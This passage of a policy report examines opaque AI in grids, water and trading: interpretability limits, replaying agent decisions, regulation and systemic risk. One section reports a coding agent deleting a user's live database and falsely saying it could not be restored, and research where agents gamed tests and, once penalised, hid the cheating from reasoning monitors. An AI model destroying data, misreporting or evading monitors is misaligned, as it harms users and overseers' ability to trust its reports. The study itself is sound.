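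Experts disagree about how soon such methods will be useful. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review reported on a post by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata argues that networks are more orderly than researchers had thought. For example, a unit in an old image network that responded to both cars and cats turned out to respond to a V shape found in both. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata's group has promised technical results on modern language models. For now, an operator should not connect a network assuming that somebody will be able to interpret it after a failure.

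### Asking an agent for its reasons

A language-model agent will produce an explanation if asked, but the explanation may be false. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, then told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded.

Reasoning that an agent writes while it works is better evidence of why it acted than an answer it writes afterwards. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied coding agents that sometimes cheated, for instance by making a test program exit before it could report a failure. A second model that read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the actions and results caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the agent learned to cheat without writing about it. How useful the reasoning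 is therefore depends on how the supplier trained the model, which an operator may not know.

These results are consistent with the earlier tests, in which models seldom mentioned a planted hint that had changed their answer. A model's written reasoning often contains the real cause of a decision, but if it omits a possible cause, that is only weak evidence that the cause played no part. None of this work covers agents in control rooms or on trading desks.

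Investigators can test a stated reason as they would any other suspected cause. Suppose an agent orders 500 spare valves and gives low stock as the reason. The investigators replay the task 50 times with the original records and 50 times with the stock figure raised to a comfortable level. If the agent places the order in 40 of the first 50 runs and 39 of the second 50, low stock was not the reason. They can then change the supplier's e-mail, the budget or the wording of the instructions until the agent places the order less often.

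### Explanation or prediction

CISA and its partners list longer recovery times and harder troubleshooting among the effects of opaque AI. They encourage operators to look for models and tools that make AI decisions easier to understand. But they call it "an open question" whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology, since those techniques exist mainly to help AI developers.

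ERCOT's Tirupati and Fu are more confident. They call explainable AI essential to a smarter grid and expect it to improve forecasts of how large, flexible customers use electricity, by showing the effect of weather, time of day and prices. Their presentation reports no measured benefits. They also cite four principles from the US standards body NIST, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its decision. Evidence from attribution methods suggests that operators are less able to verify this principle than the other three.

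One reply is that operators can manage without an explanation if they can reliably predict what the network will do, as they do with colleagues. The agencies' guidance partly supports this view, because it says operators must understand the states in which an AI system can fail and know its rate of false alarms. That knowledge comes from testing. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour in 1,000, and a network detects 90% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours it gives about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false, which is more useful for the duty operator to know than anything a heat map shows.

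However, predictions are reliable only for conditions like those already tested. The engineers at the tank could predict the pump's behaviour at negative prices only after they had tested it at negative prices. Twenty inputs that can each be high or low give over a million combinations, and somebody has to decide which ones to test. A correct account of the mechanism would be the best guide to where else the network is likely to fail. Prediction is enough for running a system within known limits, and operators can have it today. They most need an explanation when they want to extend those limits, which they should do only as far as new tests allow.

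### When no firm holds all the records

The evidence may be split between several organisations, whereas this section has so far assumed that one has both the network and its logs. In a market, an exchange has the orders, but only the trading firms have the inputs that led to them, and each firm has only its own. The supplier may have the only copy of the weights. When a power cut stops driverless taxis, a utility, a city and a taxi company each have part of the evidence. American regulators needed months to combine the order records of the 2010 flash crash, and those records did not include any program's inputs.

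The first obstacle is that firms' clocks may disagree. Suppose one firm sells and another sells 30 milliseconds later. If the first firm's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast, the combined records show the second firm selling first, by 20 milliseconds, and investigators may blame the wrong network for starting a price fall. European rules require high-frequency trading firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time. American rules generally allow brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, so investigators comparing two brokers' records can't be sure of the order of events less than a tenth of a second apart.

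The first firm selling before the second doesn't prove that its sales caused the second firm's. The second firm's network may have reacted to those sales, or both firms' networks may have reacted to the same false headline. To find out, investigators would rerun the second network with the first firm's orders removed from its price data. If it still sells, the headline or some other shared input is the better explanation.

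Firms will not willingly hand over their networks for a joint replay, but they may not have to. For each moment, a neutral body could give every firm the recorded inputs, let it run its own saved version in private, collect only the resulting orders, and use them to calculate the next moment's prices. To prevent a firm from substituting a less harmful version, each could deposit a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the network's weights, on the day the network goes live. Regulators do not appear to have run such a replay, and it would be slow and expensive with more than a few firms.

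Operators can address some of the problem in advance through agreements with their suppliers. CISA and its partners advise them to define the responsibilities of the AI developer, the equipment supplier and whoever connects the two. The agencies also want suppliers to disclose where a model is hosted and to tell customers about any signs they find that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A water company should add a clause requiring the supplier to keep each old version of the model available for replay for at least as long as the company keeps its own logs. Otherwise, an overnight update by the supplier could make last week's decision impossible to reproduce.

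If a full joint replay is impossible, a regulator could still find shared weaknesses with a simpler test: sending the same ten minutes of recorded market data to 20 firms and asking what each firm's network would have done. If 17 networks would have sold, the regulator would not know which firm started the fall, but it would know that a similar shock could produce the same rush to sell.

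## Rules and supervision across many firms

Most rules on automated systems apply to one firm at a time. They require a trading firm to be able to stop its own algorithm, or a utility to keep its own lines within limits. Every firm can follow these rules while the market or service they share becomes more fragile.

### Why sound firms can add up to a fragile market

The AFM worries that sensible firms can do harm together. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the firm that causes it.

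Suppose ten equal firms trade with similar networks. Any one of them could switch to a design that earns £1 million a year less but sells at different times from the others, which would cut the market's expected losses from crashes by £5 million a year. The firm bears only a tenth of those losses, so it would give up £1 million to save itself £0.5 million, and it keeps the common design. If all ten switched and the savings added up, each would give up £1 million a year and save £5 million.

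In this example, even a careful manager who was willing to pay would not know which design to choose, because she cannot see what the other nine firms use and they have commercial reasons not to tell her. Cecchetti and colleagues add that a few AI suppliers may build their own attitude to risk into products that many institutions use, and that this attitude may not keep the financial system stable.

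### What trading firms and banks must do now

RTS 6, a European Union regulation, has applied to algorithmic trading since January 2018. Firms must test an algorithm before using it, set limits on the price and size of orders, monitor trading in real time, and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. The algorithm must not contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also check each year that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. This check tests whether a firm's computers can cope with a busy day, but it doesn't test how other firms' algorithms will behave that day.

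The American market access rule of 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million. The rule works equally well whether a person or a neural network produced the order, but it sets no limit on brokers' combined orders. Twenty brokers with limits of $500 million each can together sell $10 billion of shares in the same minute without breaking the rule.

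On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, as announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. It still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance therefore covers a bank's price-forecasting network but not a language-model agent that acts on the forecast, although the agent is probably harder to test.

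The FDIC's official notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), is addressed to every institution the FDIC supervises, but states that the guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak describes the guidance more narrowly, as applying to banks above that size. The guidance does not cover hedge funds or independent trading firms.

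### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems must manage the risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. High-risk uses include safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is, roughly, one whose failure would endanger people or property, such as a system that monitors water pressure, an example given in the Act's preamble. A demand forecast that helps a utility buy cheap electricity would probably not count, even though a biased forecast can leave the grid short of reserve.

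These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cars, trains and aircraft mostly follow their own safety laws. Systems on the market before the deadline generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so a water controller installed in 2027 could run for years outside the rules.

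Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list. Its financial entries cover decisions about individuals: credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. This fits a wider criticism by Cecchetti and colleagues, who argue that AI laws written to protect individuals cannot deal with most sources of systemic risk.

### What grid operators must do

North American grid operators have had to follow mandatory reliability standards since 2007, under a law that Congress passed after the 2003 blackout. The standards mostly prescribe results. For example, operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, whatever software they use.

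The grid also has reliability coordinators, which monitor wide areas and can order other companies to act, even to disconnect customers. Financial markets have no equivalent. An exchange can halt trading on its own venue, but nobody can see every firm's position and order one of them to keep buying. Coordinators, however, can see power flows but not the neural networks that influence them. If ten utilities use the same forecasting tool, a coordinator will see nothing unusual until all ten forecasts are wrong on the same hot day.

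### What firms have to report

Regulators learn of many failures through compulsory reports, which have different triggers and deadlines:

| Who reports | What they report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms | Major computer incidents | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
| EU energy, water and transport companies | Significant security incidents | 24 hours |
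| Suppliers of high-risk AI in the EU | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 2 days for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US banks | Serious computer-security incidents | 36 hours |
| US electricity companies | Major disturbances | 1 hour for the most serious |
| US operators of driverless cars | Serious crashes | 5 days |

The duty on suppliers of high-risk AI presumably has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. It is also narrow, because it covers a disruption of infrastructure only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. A blackout that ends after 16 hours might not qualify unless it also injured people or damaged property.

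All these duties apply only when something visibly goes wrong. The American rule on driverless cars covers crashes, so it does not require companies to report a fleet that stops and blocks the road. Firms would also not have to report that their networks had all sold at once if each network had worked as designed. Aviation partly addresses this problem through a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, in which pilots and controllers report near misses. A similar system for AI could collect cases in which a limit or an alert employee prevented harm.

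### The dispute over "wait and see"

British financial regulators have relied on two principles. First, rules should be technology-neutral, so a firm must meet the same standard whether it uses a spreadsheet or a neural network. Second, a named senior manager is accountable for each important part of a firm and can't use a machine's error as an excuse.

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators and the Treasury "are not doing enough to manage the risks" (Jones, 2026, *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*). It described their approach as "wait and see". According to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*, the committee wanted stress tests designed for AI, and guidance by the end of 2026 on how much senior managers should be expected to understand. It also wanted the Treasury to bring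 the major AI and cloud providers under financial regulators' oversight by then.

Breeden replied for the Bank of England on 1 April that the existing rules were flexible and focused on outcomes. The Bank's 2023 principles on model risk covered any technology, but it had deliberately included points relevant to AI. When it consulted firms in 2022, many saw no regulatory barrier to using AI safely. Breeden also cited the Bank's surveys, its meetings with firms and a joint group with industry on AI risks. The Bank judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the system, though the risks could grow rapidly. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and described work on AI scenarios, but gave no date for a dedicated AI stress test.

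The consultation only weakly supports her case. Firms said that the rules did not stop them from using AI, which is little evidence of whether the rules would prevent them from jointly causing a crash. The Bank's argument about timing is better, because a detailed rule written in 2023 for price-forecasting networks might have been of little use for the language-model agents of 2026.

Breeden said on 30 June that authorities must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules were still sufficient. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 widened the question from whether firms could govern their models to include whether regulators had "the visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain what the models did collectively. Bank staff had begun detailed studies of AI agents in payments and trading. This was only a shift in emphasis, since the April letter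 had already said that the Bank was keeping its approach under review, and the July report proposed no new rule for trading models.

Even if each of the ten firms in the earlier example had an accountable manager who understood her network perfectly, they would all still choose the same design. Personal accountability therefore cannot solve this problem, and neither can the guidance the committee demands on what managers should know. The stress tests it demands would come closer, provided that they include many firms at once.

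### Proposals aimed at the whole system

| Proposal | What it would detect | Main cost | Has it been tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test across firms | Firms that would sell together or count on the same buyers | A year or more of work for firms and regulators | Yes, with human decisions |
| Register of models and suppliers | Many firms depending on one product | Constant updating | Yes for suppliers to EU finance; for models, mainly inside individual banks |
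| Oversight of shared suppliers | Weak backups and recovery plans | Specialist staff, and fees for suppliers | Yes, in the EU and, since July 2026, Britain |
| Measure of model diversity | Networks that react alike under stress | Access to the models or their outputs | Apparently not by any regulator |

The Bank of England's first system-wide stress test, in 2023 and 2024, found that many funds expected to borrow more from banks during a shock, but the banks planned to lend less than the funds expected. No single firm could have found this mismatch, because each plan looked reasonable until the Bank compared them. A second test now covers private markets.

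In those exercises, people say what they would do, but nobody can reliably say what an opaque network would do. Firms would instead have to run their networks on the invented shock, using the private replay described earlier for investigations. The Bank's current simulations of herding use experimental agents rather than firms' own systems. AFM suggests that firms test for synchronised behaviour under RTS 6, but each firm would still test alone.

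EU financial firms already have to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The AI Act will require high-risk AI in critical infrastructure to be registered at national level. New York's order also requires utilities to list their uses of AI, but only once.

A regulator could summarise such a register by squaring each model's share of trading and adding up the results. If four models handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of trading, the total is 0.30, which is the chance that two pounds of trading picked at random went through the same model. But if the second and third models are adapted versions of the first, the true shares are 90% and 10%, and the total is 0.82. A register that lists only product names would not show this, so it has to record what each model was built from. Even then, it would not show when models built independently by different firms had learned the same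 strategy.

**Shared suppliers.** Of the systems that British financial firms rated most important, 53% contained AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first four critical third parties, effective 13 July. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing these companies (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

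The designations meet the committee's demand on cloud providers but only part of its demand on AI. Google and Microsoft both supply AI models, but oversight covers only specific services that are important to the whole system. None of the nine companies mainly develops AI models.

The regime also has a more basic limit, because it is meant to manage the risk that a supplier's service fails or is disrupted. If one supplier's model ran without interruption but gave 50 banks the same bad advice, the service would not have failed in the ordinary sense. Cecchetti and colleagues make a similar criticism of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which they say aims to keep suppliers running but does not address the systemic risks those suppliers create.

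**Model diversity.** Suppose 20 firms' networks each typically buy or sell a net £10 million of shares in a minute. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' orders, their combined orders typically come to

£10 million × √(20 + 380ρ)

With ρ = 0, buying and selling mostly cancel out and the total is about £45 million. With ρ = 0.8 it is £180 million, close to the £200 million that would result if all 20 always moved together. A regulator could estimate ρ from past trading records, but records from calm days may be a poor guide to behaviour under stress, so it would also need to see how the networks respond to hypothetical shocks.

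Acting on the measure would be harder. If regulators rewarded diversity, firms might make superficial changes to their models or choose worse ones. Publishing the results might also make collusion easier by helping firms work out what their rivals were doing.

### What the ESRB's advisers and the AFM recommend

Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, believe that existing tools will probably be enough if authorities recalibrate them. This view is closer to the Bank of England's than to its critics'. They suggest adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, using circuit breakers more widely, and preparing central banks to lend faster and to more kinds of institution. These measures would help the system absorb a shock but would not reveal which models had caused it. Capital requirements also limit how much banks can lend.

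They also suggest that supervisors could demand extra capital from a bank that uses or oversees AI imprudently. In the ten-firm example, a yearly charge above £0.5 million on the common design would make switching worthwhile. But a charge for imprudence would not have this effect, because a bank could oversee a popular model carefully and still add to the number of firms relying on it. The charge would have to depend on how many other firms used the model, which supervisors can't know without a register.

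Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest two ways to change incentives. AI suppliers could be made to bear part of the losses their products cause, and firms could have to show that they are sophisticated enough to use those products. Mortgage borrowers and bank managers already face comparable requirements. Making suppliers share losses depends on clear legal responsibility for harm, which Cecchetti and colleagues say does not yet exist. They also want labels on financial products that use AI. Labels would inform investors but would not show whether a fund's model resembles many others.

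Their most important proposal may be that authorities pool specialists and computing power across borders, since no single authority could easily afford enough of either. They write that a supervisor who relies on conventional tools to watch systems that learn will be "blind to emerging risks". They concede that regulators never matched high-frequency traders' technology and that no systemic harm seems to have followed, but they expect AI to spread much more widely than high-frequency trading did.

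AFM's recommendations are more specific to trading. Every agent that can place or cancel an order would need a registered sponsor, either a person or a company, and any agent created by another would inherit its creator's regulatory status. Firms would have to record model versions, retraining, changes of objective and human interventions. These measures would be fairly cheap for firms that already keep good logs, and they would help investigators find out whose system acted. They would not by themselves reveal that many systems were about to act together.

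AFM asks whether supervisors need new powers to intervene when interactions between models disrupt a market. It raises this question for debate and does not say what the powers should be. One candidate is a market-wide stop for AI trading, which has the difficulties described earlier. A milder power would let a supervisor tell several firms to reduce their positions gradually if a stress test showed that they would all sell at once. The firms would probably object, correctly, that each of them had obeyed every rule.

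### Failures that cross from one sector to another

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, and banks and hospitals lost systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand, which took days. The fault was in ordinary software, but a faulty update to a widely used AI model could also spread from one supplier to finance, transport and health care on the same morning.

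Britain's new powers over critical suppliers cover only their services to finance. Financial regulators can examine how a cloud company would restore service to banks, but not to railways or water companies. The rules do not require anyone to decide which customer the cloud company should reconnect first. In its July report, the Bank of England cited a government cyber security bill that should strengthen energy and telecoms, on which finance depends, and called for closer coordination between British authorities.

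The EU has gone further on paper, with a directive that requires governments to assess how critical infrastructure sectors depend on one another. But the directive exempts banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure from most of its duties on companies because other EU laws already cover them, so the companies most likely to fail together have separate sets of duties.

When regulators review each sector separately, they can approve plans that cannot all work at once. In a two-day power cut, for example, a bank's plan might rely on staff approving payments by mobile phone. The phone company's masts have batteries for a few hours and then need generators, so its plan relies on diesel deliveries. The fuel company's plan relies on drivers who can pay by card and on open roads, but stalled driverless taxis are blocking one of the roads. Each regulator could find its own company's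 plan sensible, because the circular dependence is visible only when someone reads all the plans together.

Joint exercises are the most direct way to find such circles. NERC, the North American grid body, has run one called GridEx every two years since 2011, with some telecoms and financial companies taking part. Its scenarios centre on cyber and physical attacks. An exercise about an opaque network would need to start differently. The operators would not know whether they faced an attack, a broken sensor or a model giving bad advice, and each company would have to decide what to tell the others before anyone had found the cause.
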